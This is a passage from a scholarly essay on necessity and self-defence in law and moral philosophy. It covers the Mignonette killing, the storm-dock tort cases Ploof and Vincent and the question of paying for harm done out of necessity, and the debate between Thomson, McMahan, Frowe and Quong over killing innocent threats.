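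The outcome in 1884 was closer to mitigation than to an excuse, because the men still received some punishment. Swiss law can reach a similar result without relying on mercy. Under article 18 of the *Swiss Criminal Code*, a person who could reasonably have been expected to give up the endangered interest receives a reduced penalty, and a person who could not reasonably have been expected to do so commits no offence. A Swiss court could therefore hold that Dudley should have accepted death, but it would still have to reduce his sentence. Mercy is more flexible, because a government can respond to facts that no statute anticipated, but the prisoner has no right to it.

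### Hereth on excuse and self-defence

The public sympathy for Dudley and Stephens does not show that people thought the killing was permissible, because they may only have thought that it was too much to expect the men to starve. Hereth makes a similar argument about self-defence to support the pacifist view that it is always wrong to harm people physically without their consent.

In Hereth's main example, Villain puts a gun to Victim's head and threatens to shoot unless Victim kills him. Nearly everyone thinks that Victim may kill Villain, which seems to refute pacifism. Hereth separates this reaction into several judgments, including that Victim is not to blame, is not liable to be harmed for killing Villain, and cannot reasonably be expected to die instead. An excuse explains these three judgments about as well as a justification does. Only the further judgment that the killing is permissible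 requires a justification, and people tend to infer that judgment from the thought that Victim could not be expected to die.

Hereth adds that duress requires a grave and imminent threat that the person can escape only by doing the act in question. Justified self-defence has the same requirements, so anyone who meets them is also under duress and has an excuse, whether or not the killing is permissible.

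This argument has trouble with a case that Hereth takes from Helen Frowe, in which Villain threatens to shoot a hostage unless the hostage kills a third person. Frowe thinks the hostage might be excused for killing but would act impermissibly. The hostage and Victim are under the same pressure, yet most people see a great difference between shooting the gunman and shooting a stranger. Hereth replies that pointing to the gunman's guilt assumes the justification in dispute. But the intuition that the two cases differ is widely shared, and duress alone does not explain the difference.

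The excuse explanation is more plausible for the *Mignonette*, because Parker, like the stranger, had threatened nobody. Sympathy for the sailors is therefore weak evidence that the killing was justified. A better test is to imagine a healthy outsider who reached the boat with no food and no way to take anyone off. Anyone who thinks the outsider should have killed Parker to feed the other three must think the killing was justified, because the outsider could not plead that he would otherwise have starved.

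## The tort view: harm may be permitted but must be paid for

A criminal court has to convict or acquit, but a civil court can hold that someone was free to cause a loss and still order him to pay for it. American judges developed this approach in two cases about boats tied to docks in storms, and philosophers have since applied it to many other emergencies.

### Ploof v. Putnam

In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), Justice Munson took the facts from the plaintiff's complaint because there had been no trial. On 13 November 1904, Ploof was sailing a loaded sloop on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a violent storm arose. He tied the sloop to a dock on Putnam's island, but Putnam's servant untied it. The storm drove the sloop ashore, destroyed it, and threw the family into the water, injuring them. Ploof sued, and Putnam answered that the alleged facts, even if true, gave Ploof no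 legal claim.

The Supreme Court of Vermont disagreed. Munson cited old examples of emergencies that made it lawful to enter another person's land. A traveller may cross a field if something suddenly blocks the road, and a man running from an attacker may cut through a stranger's property. He thought the doctrine had special force when lives were at stake. Putnam also objected that Ploof had not ruled out mooring to a natural object nearby, but the court left such details for the trial.

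A landowner can normally make a trespasser leave. If Ploof's allegations were true, Putnam had no right to do so while the storm lasted, and he was liable for the harm that resulted when his servant forced the sloop to leave. The judges did not have to decide who would have paid if the sloop had stayed and damaged the dock.

### Vincent and the replaced ropes

In the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent et al. v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the dock did suffer damage. On 27 November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at Vincent's dock in Duluth. When the crew finished at about ten at night, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour and was still rising. The master signalled for a tug, but none could come. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing ropes as they broke or wore through, sometimes with thicker ones. Wind and waves kept lifting the ship and throwing it against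 the dock. The dock owners claimed $1,200, according to Occidental College's *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, and a jury awarded them $500.

The dock owners said the master had been careless to stay. The judges disagreed and found that he had shown good judgment and seamanship. They still upheld the award, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by holding it where it would damage the dock. If the *Reynolds* had lost power and drifted into the dock, or if its ropes had broken without anyone's fault and it had struck another boat, its owner would have owed nothing.

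The Supreme Court of Minnesota based much of its argument on two comparisons. A starving man may take food without moral guilt, but he ought to pay for it when he can. And if the crew had taken a valuable cable lying on the dock and used it to hold the ship, nobody would deny that the cable's owner could recover its value. The court also thought that Ploof would have had to pay for any damage to Putnam's dock, though the Vermont judges had not said so.

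Judge Lewis dissented, joined by one colleague. He argued that if the ship was lawfully at the dock when the storm broke, and the master could not safely leave, the damage was an unavoidable accident. As he understood the majority, the shipowner would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held, or if the crew had used stronger ones from the start. He saw no reason why replacing worn ropes should make the owner liable.

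The majority's reasoning does not really depend on the ropes having been replaced. A master who could cast off but stays tied up is using the dock to protect his ship, whether the ropes are old or new. New ropes only make the choice easier to see. Lewis had a better argument, which Sussmann quotes in *The Defence of Private Necessity and the Problem of Compensation*. Lewis wrote that someone who builds a dock and contracts with shipowners to use it accepts the risk that a storm will trap a ship there. Vincent and the shipping company were already doing business, so they could have agreed beforehand who would pay for storm damage, whereas Ploof was a stranger to Putnam and had no such chance. This makes *Vincent* an awkward model for emergencies between strangers, though most later writers have used it as one.

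### When the owner bears the loss

An English court had reached a different result three centuries earlier in *Mouse's Case*. A ferryman was carrying 47 passengers by barge from Gravesend to London when a storm put them all in danger. One passenger threw another's casket overboard to lighten the barge, and the casket's owner sued him. As Munson recounts it, the court held that any passenger could lawfully do this to save the lives on board. If the ferryman had overloaded the barge, the owner could sue the ferryman. If the storm alone caused the danger, everyone had to bear his own loss.

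If the barge had sunk, the casket would presumably have gone down with it, so throwing it overboard may not have deprived the owner of anything he would otherwise have kept. This is an important difference from Vincent's dock, which the *Reynolds* would not have damaged if the crew had let the ship go.

Maritime law shares the loss of jettisoned cargo under a rule called general average. Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, explains that the owners of the ship and all the cargo contribute in proportion, including the person whose goods went overboard. Passengers pay nothing for having been saved. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ship is worth $15,000, one merchant's cargo $4,000 and another's $1,000. The crew throw out the $1,000 cargo and save the rest. The loss is 5 per cent of the total, so the shipowner pays $750, the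 first merchant pays $200, and the second bears the remaining $50.

Public necessity, which means harming property to protect the community, also often leaves the owner unpaid. The best-known American example is *Surocco v. Geary*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1853. On 24 December 1849, fire was spreading through San Francisco. Geary, the city's alcalde (chief magistrate), had Surocco's house and store blown up to stop it. Surocco and the other owners were still carrying out their goods. They sued Geary for $65,000 and won $7,500 at trial, but lost on appeal.

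Chief Justice Murray reasoned that private rights give way in such an emergency, because otherwise one stubborn owner could let a city burn by protecting a house that was about to burn anyway. He traced the rule to the same natural law that lets a shipwrecked person keep a plank even if someone else dies. He also held that the constitutional right to compensation for property taken for public use did not apply, because destroying a house during a fire was not a taking of that kind. The necessity had to be clearly shown, and someone who pulled down a house without apparent need would be liable.

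The fire passed over the site within minutes, so the house, like the casket, would have been lost anyway. But the owners could have rescued more of their goods, perhaps all, if Geary had waited. The Supreme Court of California refused to compensate them for the goods as well as the house, because delay could have made the explosion useless. That risk justifies Geary's decision not to wait, but it does not explain why the owners should bear a loss that benefited their neighbours.

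A good reason not to make the official pay personally is that fear of being sued may stop him from acting. Sussmann cites an American judge who in 1788 blamed the scale of the Great Fire of London on the Lord Mayor, who had not pulled down houses because he feared being sued for trespass. The public could pay instead. But two years before *Surocco*, the same California court had held that the city was not liable when its mayor had a building pulled down during a fire, as Bennett records in *Correas v. City of San Francisco*. An owner in Surocco's position therefore had nobody to sue. Murray hoped the legislature would provide for compensation, as New York City had done by ordinance in 1806.

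Judges elsewhere have doubted that owners should bear such losses. The *Vincent* majority remarked in passing that when public necessity requires private property for public purposes, "compensation must be made". In 1964 the House of Lords held that the British government owed an oil company compensation for destroying its installations to keep them from an invading enemy. Parliament cancelled the debt by statute the following year.

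### The American rule and its rivals

In 1926 the legal scholar Francis Bohlen gave the rule in *Vincent* its usual name, "incomplete privilege", meaning a legal permission to cause harm that leaves a duty to pay for the damage. The landowner may not drive off a person in danger, and that person owes nothing for merely being on the land but must pay for any material harm he does.

The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, adopted the idea in its Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Section 197 of the second edition, published in 1965 and still in use, lets a person enter or stay on someone else's land if this is, or reasonably appears to be, necessary to prevent serious harm to himself, another person, land or belongings. He must pay for any harm he does there, unless the owner's own wrongdoing or carelessness caused the danger. Section 263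 applies the same rule to movable property. In one illustration, a pharmacist refuses to sell the only available bottle of medicine a customer needs to survive. The customer may take it but must pay for it.

The privilege shields the person who enters from a lawsuit and can also preserve his right to compensation if he is injured there. Cohan (2007), in *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights*, describes a Massachusetts case in which a large dog chased a girl on her way home from school. She escaped across a field behind a stranger's house, where the stranger's dog attacked her. State law made dog owners liable for such injuries unless the victim was trespassing. The court held that she had been entitled to enter, so the exception did not apply.

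Justice Gorsuch quoted section 197 in a separate opinion in *Case v. Montana* (2026), in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed police officers to enter a home without a warrant because they reasonably believed that a suicidal man inside needed help. He described the section as a common modern summary of the old emergency rule, but he quoted only the part that permits entry, so his opinion is not authority on the duty to pay. The wording of the rule may change, because the American Law Institute is preparing a new Restatement of property law. Its members approved the first sections on trespass to land in 2021, according to *Restatement of the Law Fourth, Property*.

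English and Canadian law are less settled. UBC Wiki's *Necessity*, part of a Canadian casebook, reports two competing views. The first treats private necessity as an incomplete defence, as in American law. The second holds that it is no defence, and that its only effect is that a court will not order the person in advance to stay away. The person would have to pay under either view, but the entry is lawful only under the first.

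The cases do not all fit either view. In 1912 the English Court of Appeal excused a man from liability for burning heather on a neighbour's land, because he was trying to stop a fire there from reaching land where his employer had shooting rights. In the Canadian case *Munn* (1967), hurricane-force wind pressed a ship against the Newfoundland wharf where it was unloading coal, causing damage that cost $6,500 to repair. The wharf's lawyers learned of *Vincent* only from an editor's note printed with the trial judgment, and relied on it on appeal. The judges ruled for the ship, distinguishing *Vincent* because nobody had shown that the crew took steps to save the ship at the wharf's expense. They added that if they had to choose, they would lean towards Lewis's dissent.

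Germany has settled much of this by statute. Under section 904 of its Civil Code, an owner may not prevent interference with his property if it is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened damage is disproportionately greater than the damage to his property, but he may demand compensation. Christie thinks it unclear whether the right to compensation applies when someone destroys property to save a life, though the section's wording makes no exception for that case.

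### Three rules in figures

A court could have refused the master of the *Reynolds* permission to stay at the dock, let him stay for free, or let him stay if the company paid for the damage. Suppose the ship was worth $20,000, a hypothetical figure, and would certainly have been lost if the crew had cast off. The jury put the damage to the dock at $500.

| Rule | Result | Shipowner loses | Dock owner loses |
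|---|---|---|---|
| No permission, and the dock owner casts the ship off | Ship lost, dock intact | $20,000 | $0 |
| Free permission | Ship saved, dock damaged | $0 | $500 |
| Paid permission | Ship saved, dock damaged | $500 | $0 |

If the law did not permit the shipowner to use the dock without consent, the two sides might still make a deal. The dock owner would accept anything above $500, and the shipowner would pay almost $20,000. If they settled on $10,000, the ship would survive, but the dock owner would profit by $9,500 from someone else's emergency. They might also fail to agree before the ropes broke. In *Ploof* a family was on board, which makes such bargaining look much worse.

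The other two rules both save the ship and destroy $500 of property, but they differ in who bears the loss and in what the master has reason to do. Suppose that casting off would carry only a 2 per cent chance of losing the $20,000 ship. The expected loss would be $400, which is less than the damage to the dock. If the company does not have to pay for that damage, the master will stay anyway. If it does, he does better to cast off whenever the risk is below 2.5 per cent, where the expected loss equals $500. Having to pay also gives him a reason to spend $50 on padding that would prevent $200 of damage.

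One witness in *Vincent* testified that at worst the ship could have run onto a soft, muddy bank. The court replied that he had not been in Duluth that night and that the master did not have to try every possible experiment. If the law permits the harm but requires payment for it, it matters less whether a court decides such questions correctly, because the person who makes the choice also pays for the damage. But a dock owner who expects to be paid has less reason to build a dock that can withstand storms.

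### Why a permitted act should cost anything

The $500 award needs a justification beyond efficiency, because the master was not careless and the court approved of his decision. One explanation is that he infringed the dock owners' right without violating it. On Judith Jarvis Thomson's account of that distinction, someone who merely infringes a right is not to blame, but he owes compensation because the other person had a right that he not act as he did.

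The philosopher Joel Feinberg applied this to a backpacker caught in an unexpected blizzard. He breaks into an empty cabin, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Jules Coleman, a philosopher of law, gave a simpler example. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident and will soon fall into a coma. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out, makes sure she will have enough insulin for the day, and takes what he needs. Both writers hold that these acts are justified, that the owners must be paid, and that failing to pay them violates their rights.

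Christie reports that, for Coleman, Hal is justified in taking Carla's insulin only if he compensates her, as if they had made a contract after the fact. On that view, a rich diabetic could rightly take the insulin, but a poor one in the same danger would have to fall into a coma or do wrong. The *Vincent* judges gave a better answer: a starving man who takes food must pay for it once he is able to. Hal can therefore be justified when he takes the insulin, and commit a separate wrong later if he is able to pay and refuses.

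In *Property Right and Tortious Wrong in Vincent v. Lake Erie*, Keating (2005) argues that the wrong lies in saving the ship by damaging the dock and then leaving the dock owner to pay for the repairs. Fairness, on his account, requires whoever benefits from a decision to bear its costs. He rejects the idea that the debt comes from the dock owner's right to keep others out, which he thinks the emergency extinguishes.

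The rules on harmless entry support Keating on the first point. If a ship ties up in a storm and does no damage, its owner owes nothing, even though the dock owner wanted to keep the dock for himself. Thomson's account can allow for this if the dock owner has two rights, one to exclude other people and one not to have his property damaged, and the storm suspends only the first. The remaining disagreement is about why the ship's owner must pay for damage. Thomson would say that the damage itself calls for payment, and Keating that the wrong to the dock owner lies in keeping the gain without paying.

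A third explanation appeals to unjust enrichment, the principle that a person should give up a benefit that it would be unfair to keep at someone else's expense. Keating also uses this idea, and his version explains why the company owed only $500 after saving a $20,000 ship. Most of the risk from the storm lay with the ship before anyone touched the dock, so the company's unfair gain was the $500 cost it shifted to the dock owners.

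Unjust enrichment explains liability less well if the rescue fails. If the *Reynolds* had battered the dock all night and then sunk, the company would have had no benefit to return, but the dock would still have needed repairs. Section 197 makes a person liable for any harm done in using the privilege, even if nothing is saved. That rule fits Thomson's explanation, or the part of Keating's that rests on wrongful loss, better than it fits unjust enrichment.

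The theories also disagree about rescuers. If a passer-by breaks down a stranger's fence to reach a drowning child, the second Restatement makes the passer-by pay for the damage, even though the child received the benefit. A theory based on enrichment would make the child's family pay, and Keating's principle that costs should follow benefits supports the same result. Bohlen thought that someone who destroys property to save other people's lives should owe nothing. The first Restatement, published in 1934, left the question open, which was probably wiser than the second's answer.

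### Christie's objection

Christie thinks lawyers and philosophers have drawn nearly the opposite of the right lessons from *Vincent*. In his view, a person who destroys property to save a life legally owes nothing if he did not cause the danger. He also thinks a person has no general permission to destroy someone else's property to save his own, even if he is willing to pay.

His evidence on the first point is substantial. *Vincent* was about property, since nothing in the opinions suggests that the crew were in danger, and the remark about the starving man was not part of the decision. *Mouse's Case* and *Southport* (1956) did involve lives, and the property owners lost both. In *Southport*, a tanker in difficulty discharged oil to avoid breaking up, and the oil fouled the shore. The House of Lords held that the shipowners did not have to pay for the clean-up because they had not been negligent.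 The trial judge had said that the safety of lives and the safety of property were "beyond comparison". In 1881 the Supreme Court of California likewise held that people who had cut a levee had a full defence if they needed to do so to save life. The reporters who drafted section 263 admitted that there was "scarcely any authority" for it, and the case they cited was *Mouse's Case*.

The older cases do not all support Christie. In *Gilbert v. Stone* (1648), twelve armed men threatened to kill the defendant unless he entered the plaintiff's land and took his horse, and the court held him liable. Christie replies that the court did not recognise any permission to take the horse. That is a fair objection to citing the case for an incomplete privilege, but the defendant still had to pay for something he did to stay alive. *Mouse's Case* also supports Christie less than it seems to if the casket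 would have sunk with the barge anyway.

Christie also argues, on practical grounds, that a pilot who has to make a forced landing should choose the safest field without worrying that it contains valuable flower beds. The pilot should do so, but someone whose own life depends on the landing is unlikely to risk it to save the flowers. The argument is much stronger as a reason to exempt from payment a rescuer who is in no danger himself and could walk away.

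He asks whether someone could destroy a Van Gogh to protect a Bible that has been in the same family for 350 years, or the Bible to protect the painting. If the law compares prices, the owner of the more expensive thing always wins. If it doesn't, both owners might claim the privilege, and whoever grabbed the other's property first would win. He objects that such a rule gives private people the state's power to take property in return for payment. In the heather case, an English court was willing to let someone damage land to protect a property interest, although the fire was already on the plaintiff's land.

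These examples are a good reason to require a large difference between the two losses, as German law does, but a weaker reason to let a $20,000 ship sink to spare a $500 dock. Christie accepts that payment was due in *Vincent*, but he describes the master's conduct as simply damaging another person's property on purpose. The court had praised the same conduct as good seamanship.

He also distinguishes destroying property from taking and using it, and denies that Hal or the backpacker has a legal right to what they consume. He points to the many hungry and homeless people in cities, whose need is often no less urgent. During the Depression, a Washington court upheld the convictions of people who had taken groceries and wanted to plead economic necessity. A general right to take would be hard to limit to emergencies such as blizzards. Still, it would be strange if a passenger could throw a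 basket of food into the sea without owing compensation but committed theft by eating from it when he was starving. A rule limited to sudden emergencies, with a duty to pay later, would cover the backpacker without creating a general right to take, but it would offer little to people in permanent poverty, whose need is just as great.

### Why payment does not buy a life

The Model Penal Code's necessity defence, which can justify killing, is based partly on tort law's acceptance of necessity. The dock cases do not support extending the defence to killing. They show that an emergency can override a property right if the owner is paid, but none of them allowed anyone to sacrifice a person. The nearest thing to such permission is Murray's remark about the plank in *Surocco*, an aside in a dispute about a house.

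Feinberg extended the duty to pay further than most writers. He imagined an aggressor who uses a child as a shield while trying to kill someone. If the intended victim unavoidably kills the child in defending himself, Feinberg thought, he should compensate the parents. In a related New York case, a clerk named Laidlaw sued the financier Russell Sage for allegedly using him as a shield against a bomb.

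If Feinberg is right, the duty to pay covers bodily harm as well as property damage. Paying for repairs to Vincent's dock leaves him roughly where he was before the storm, so he can no longer complain that someone else saved a ship at his expense. But the child receives nothing, and the parents are paid for their own loss, not for the child's. The intended victim's permission to defend himself must therefore rest on something other than his willingness to pay.

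Money cannot replace a life, but that is only part of the explanation. Money cannot replace a 350-year-old Bible either, yet most people would let someone who was freezing to death burn one. The Bible matters because of what it means to its owners, who will survive its loss, whereas a person killed to save someone else loses everything the survivor keeps.

It is harder to say whether injuries short of death may be permitted and paid for. The second Restatement allows someone with a right of entry to use reasonable force against an owner who blocks the way. Cohan thinks it would be consistent to make the entrant pay the owner's medical bills, so paid permission already covers some minor bodily harm. The first Restatement went further. In one of its illustrations, an injured man forces a driver to take him to hospital and then owes the driver for the bloodstained upholstery. Christie points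 out that this would let the injured man kidnap the driver. The second Restatement replaced the illustration with one in which a man uses a bystander's scarf as a tourniquet over the bystander's objection.

Gorsuch makes a similar distinction in a footnote to his opinion in *Case v. Montana*. In 1772 Lord Mansfield demanded strict proof of necessity from defendants who had confined a person in a madhouse for two months. Gorsuch is not surprised that the law would require much more to justify taking away someone's liberty than to excuse entering a house to protect human safety.

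Paying Parker's family a fortune would have given Dudley no better right to kill the boy. Payment could still matter if something else made a killing in a lifeboat permissible. For example, if four people had agreed to a fair lottery and the loser had been killed, the survivors might well owe support to the loser's family, even if no court could convict them.

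## Private defence against people who threaten without fault

People who kill an attacker in self-defence commit no crime and normally owe his family nothing, even if they save only their own lives. If a killing in a lifeboat fell under the same rule, the survivors would not have to show that they had saved more lives than they took. The rule clearly does not cover Parker's killing. The killing of the *William Brown*'s passengers is a harder case, because their weight was helping to sink the longboat.

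### The legal conditions

Private defence has four main conditions. Someone must face a threat, the threat must be unlawful, force must be necessary to stop it, and the force used must be proportionate to it.

Dudley could not have met any of the conditions, or pleaded an honest mistake about them, because he never believed that Parker was attacking anyone. Parker had done nothing unlawful and lay ill in the bottom of a boat that could hold all four of them. Private defence requires force to be necessary to stop a threat, and Parker posed none, even if killing him was necessary to get food. He posed no threat, so there was also no threatened harm to weigh against his death. The danger came from hunger, and Parker was in more danger from it than the others.

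In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a starving prisoner whose captors put a plump baby in his cell. She thinks he would act wrongly and without excuse if he ate the baby. She notes that some people find the killing of the cabin boy partly excusable, perhaps because he would probably have died with the others, but she does not share their view.

The threat must be unlawful, but even a nine-year-old with a knife meets this requirement. German law goes further when the danger comes from property. Section 228 of the German Civil Code lets a person damage or destroy someone else's property to avert a danger it poses, even if the owner is not at fault, provided that this is necessary and the damage is not out of proportion to the danger.

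Suppose an unmanned boat worth €5,000 breaks loose and is about to do €4,000 of damage to a jetty. Under section 228, the jetty's owner could probably sink it. The stricter test in section 904 would forbid him to use a neighbour's moored €5,000 boat as a buffer, even if that were the only way to save the jetty. Under section 228, unlike section 904, he would owe compensation only if he was to blame for the danger.

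German law therefore treats the source of a danger differently from an outsider's property, even when nobody has done wrong. Many German lawyers extend this idea, under the name "defensive necessity", to people who are dangerous without acting unlawfully. But a person, unlike a boat, has rights, and these lawyers disagree about whether defensive necessity can ever permit killing.

### Thomson on rights and falling people

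The standard example comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A man is trapped at the bottom of a well when the wind blows a woman down it. If she lands on him, he will be crushed to death, but his body will break her fall and she will survive. He can save himself only by vaporising her with a ray gun. Philosophers call her an innocent threat, a person who endangers another without being responsible for it. Most people think the man may fire.

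Thomson agrees, and reaches her explanation through three cases. In the first, a man who hates you chases you across a meadow in a truck, and you may blow it up because nothing else will stop him. Now suppose that he is blameless because a villain has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. Thomson thinks you may still blow up the truck, so the driver's fault cannot be what made it permissible in the first case. Finally, suppose that a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff above the deck where you are sunbathing. You can save yourself by shifting an awning, which will send him onto the road below. She thinks you may do this too, although he is falling and not acting at all.

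On Thomson's account, you have a right that the falling man not kill you, and he will violate it if he lands on you. Since you can prevent this only by killing him, he has no right that you not kill him. A bystander is not about to violate anyone's rights, so he keeps his right not to be killed. She also thinks that a stranger may step in to save you, because the permission comes from the threatened violation, not from the life at stake being your own.

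Thomson's critics answer that if killing without a right to kill is enough to violate someone's rights, a falling stone would violate them too. The falling piano that Thomson herself mentions would seem to violate them as well. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), McMahan argues that a right places a moral constraint on other people, and that nothing can place such a constraint on a boulder or a charging tiger. A man thrown off a cliff cannot obey a moral constraint either, so he cannot break one by landing on someone.

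The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. One, which draws on the philosopher Frances Kamm, is that only moral agents have duties, so the account can apply to the falling man but not to the stone. The other is that people can fail in a duty without choosing to or being able to help it, as when someone forgets a promise to meet a friend for lunch.

The first reply lets Thomson avoid treating stones as wrongdoers, but it does not show that a moral agent has duties while he is helpless. The lunch example is of little help because a forgetful person could have written the appointment down, whereas the falling man could have done nothing. *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion* takes a middle position, on which an intrusion that does not result from a sufficiently autonomous choice is neither just nor unjust. If that is right, the falling man will cross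 a boundary that the victim's rights protect, but a permission to kill him needs further argument.

Thomson's account also has trouble with people who are merely in the way. In one of her cases, you are running from a gunman and can escape only across a bridge that will hold one person. A man is already on it, and he will fall to his death if you run onto it. Thomson thinks you may not do so, but you surely could if he had gone there on purpose to trap you. The philosopher Helen Frowe infers that a malicious obstructor must be about to violate your right. If violation requires neither fault nor agency, the same must be true of an innocent man standing in the same place, and Thomson would have to accept that you may run onto the bridge.

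### Innocent threats and bystanders

The philosopher Michael Otsuka starts from the man in the way and draws the opposite conclusion. He and McMahan each published a version of the argument in 1994, and *Nonresponsible Killers* (McMahan, 2018) restates and defends it. A train is coming towards you, and the only refuge is a small alcove with someone already in it. You may not drag him out or crush him to save yourself. He is no more responsible for your danger than the woman falling down the well would be, so if it is wrong to kill him, it is also wrong to kill her.

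This conclusion is hard to accept because it requires the trapped man to let himself be crushed while he holds a weapon that would save him. McMahan applies it to a soldier who faces a boy of about 12 whom an enemy force has kidnapped, indoctrinated and drugged. If the boy is not at all responsible for his actions, the soldier normally may not kill him to save only himself. McMahan admits that he too is drawn to the opposite view. He suggests that people confuse a permission to kill with an excuse for killing, and carry over intuitions from the much more common case of a guilty attacker.

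Frowe replies that the falling woman, unlike the man in the alcove, is going to kill the trapped man. She calls the woman a direct threat and the man in the alcove an indirect one. She thinks people must accept greater harm to stop their own bodies from killing someone than to avoid endangering someone in other ways, and that others may enforce this duty. Frowe does not think the duty requires an innocent threat to die, so she justifies the harm beyond it as the lesser evil. Suppose, using invented figures, that death is a loss of 100 and the woman must accept a loss of up to 70 to avoid killing. Only the remaining 30 needs a lesser-evil justification, and it is far less than the 100 the trapped man would lose.

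McMahan objects that a helpless person cannot have a duty to stop falling, so someone who fires the ray gun at them is not enforcing a duty. He also doubts that it matters so much whose body kills the victim. He imagines a villain who will drop McMahan's unconscious body on someone unless McMahan accepts a heavy loss. If he accepts it, the villain will drop a stranger's body on someone else instead. McMahan might prefer that the stranger's body be used, but he puts this down to squeamishness and doesn't think he ought to accept the loss.

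His argument against the duty is strong, but his explanation of the ordinary intuition is weaker. An excuse based on fear of death would cover the trapped man, but not a calm stranger at the top of the well who shot the falling woman to save him. Thomson would allow the stranger to shoot, and anyone who agrees with her must think the killing is permissible, not just excused.

McMahan adds a qualification that is important in cases at sea. Killing an innocent threat or an innocent bystander might be justified as the lesser evil, even to save one life, if the person killed would unavoidably die soon anyway.

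### The careful driver

McMahan thinks it can be permissible to kill a blameless person in self-defence. In his 2005 article, a woman who keeps her car in good repair and always drives attentively loses control of it in a freak accident. The car will kill a pedestrian unless the pedestrian blows it up, which McMahan thinks the pedestrian may do. The driver is blameless, but she chose to drive for her own purposes and knew that this carried a tiny risk to others. Since one of the two must die, it is fairer that the person who imposed the risk should bear the harm. If they could share the harm, he thinks the pedestrian might have to accept a minor injury rather than kill her.

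On the responsibility account of liability to defensive harm, a person becomes liable by being morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, through an act that is not in fact justified, even if no one could blame her for it. McMahan compares this to strict liability in tort, where a person pays for harm she caused despite taking reasonable care. He notes that no form of tort liability is strict enough to apply to the man pushed off the cliff. If the man landed on you and merely broke your leg, he would owe you nothing.

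The account makes liability depend on whether a person could foresee a risk. McMahan describes a man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb, so that his next call will kill someone. The caller is not liable, because making a phone call is not the kind of act that endangers people. But the difference between the tiny risk of driving and the even tinier risk of phoning seems a poor basis for deciding who may be killed. Critics also point out that the pedestrian chose to walk beside a road, where she could foresee that a car might go out of control. The philosopher Seth Lazar asks why she and the driver should not toss a coin to decide who survives.

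Jonathan Quong's account is narrower. He thinks the careful driver is not liable, because careful driving benefits everyone and people have no right that others refrain from it. He contrasts her with a frightened householder who tries to kill a harmless visitor because she mistakes him for his identical twin, an escaped murderer. Her mistake is reasonable, but she is liable because she treats the visitor as though he had lost a right that he still has.

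According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Clark objected in 2026 that Quong's idea leaves out too many people. Someone who wrongly thinks his act endangers nobody also seems capable of becoming liable, as does someone who wrongly thinks a killing is the lesser evil but fully accepts that his victim has a right to live. A crew that misjudged the danger and killed a passenger to save the rest would be an example of the second case. Clark argues that the best reading of Quong's idea leads back to Thomson's account.

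Most of these accounts assume that people become liable only by threatening to wrong someone. Bowen and Goodrich (2025), in *In defense of no one*, reject that assumption. They imagine an official, Alma, who uses up resources to make life slightly better over the next century. People living several centuries later will have much worse lives than the people who would have lived then if she had conserved the resources. But her choice also changes who is born, so none of those later people are worse off than they would otherwise have been. Bowen and Goodrich think she acts wrongly without wronging anyone, and that using some force to stop her would not wrong her. They conclude that liability requires an act that is impermissible, all things considered. This extends liability to people like Alma but still excludes the woman in the well, who isn't acting at all.

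### Putting one's own life first

Quong reaches a more permissive conclusion about the well, on different grounds. He agrees that the falling woman is not liable, but holds that the trapped man has an agent-relative permission to infringe her right to save himself. The woman has no duty to give way to him, so she would be permitted to use a weapon against him if she had one.

Thomson had already attacked an earlier version of this idea. She asked why the starving prisoner may not eat the baby if people may kill because their own lives are at stake. A defender of the idea could limit the permission to killing people who will otherwise kill you, but then the permission seems to rest on that limit and not on the special importance of one's own life. She also objected to extending the permission only to the defence of loved ones, since it would be odd if a man could not be defended merely because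 nobody loved him.

Quong answers that the permission does not let people use a victim's body, or things the victim has a right to, as a means of survival. This limit rules out eating the baby. It also applies to the alcove and narrow bridge cases, because the person who needs the space would have to take it while it belongs to someone else. Dudley could not rely on the permission either, since he used Parker's body.

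The restriction answers Thomson's example only if "using someone" is understood broadly, because a person fleeing across the bridge wants to reach the other side and would be glad to find the bridge empty. Frowe criticises such restrictions in *Help! The Ethics of Rescue* (2026), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that accounts that adopt them still conflict with common judgments in many cases. The permission also fails to explain why a stranger may help, which is a serious limitation when a doctor or a court has to decide.

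### Ward's second ground in Re A

In the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Re A*, Ward relied on private defence as well as on the lesser evil. He wrote that "Mary is killing Jodie", because the strain of supplying them both would make Jodie's heart fail "as surely as a slow drip of poison". A paediatrician had also told the court that lack of oxygen in Mary's body might release substances into Jodie's blood that could damage her brain or make her prone to bleeding. Justice Kirby of the High Court of Australia noted that Ward dramatised the point by imagining how Jodie would protest if she could speak.

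Ward refused to call Mary an "unjust aggressor" and accepted that she was doing nothing unlawful. He compared her to a six-year-old boy who shoots at everyone in a school playground. The boy is too young to be criminally responsible, but someone may lawfully kill him to protect the other children. Ward saw no essential difference between killing the boy and operating to remove the threat to Jodie, and called the surgeons' plea "quasi-self-defence".

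The boy, however, is aiming a gun and pulling the trigger, while Mary was not doing anything. She was much more like the woman falling down the well, so the comparison with the boy works only if agency does not matter, as Thomson holds. Thomson's account would also let surgeons act for Jodie. On Otsuka's and McMahan's view, Mary was not liable to be killed, so the operation would need a lesser-evil justification, which her short life expectancy might provide. Quong's permission would not cover the surgeons, who were strangers to both girls. The parents had a special tie to Jodie, but they had the same tie to Mary and refused to choose between them.

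Ward's argument still takes into account that Mary's body was causing Jodie's heart to fail, which the number of lives saved leaves out. If Jodie had instead needed a transplant from another dying child, the number might have been the same, but that child's body would not have been endangering her. Section 228 makes a similar distinction for property, whether or not anyone was at fault.

### The excess passengers in the longboat

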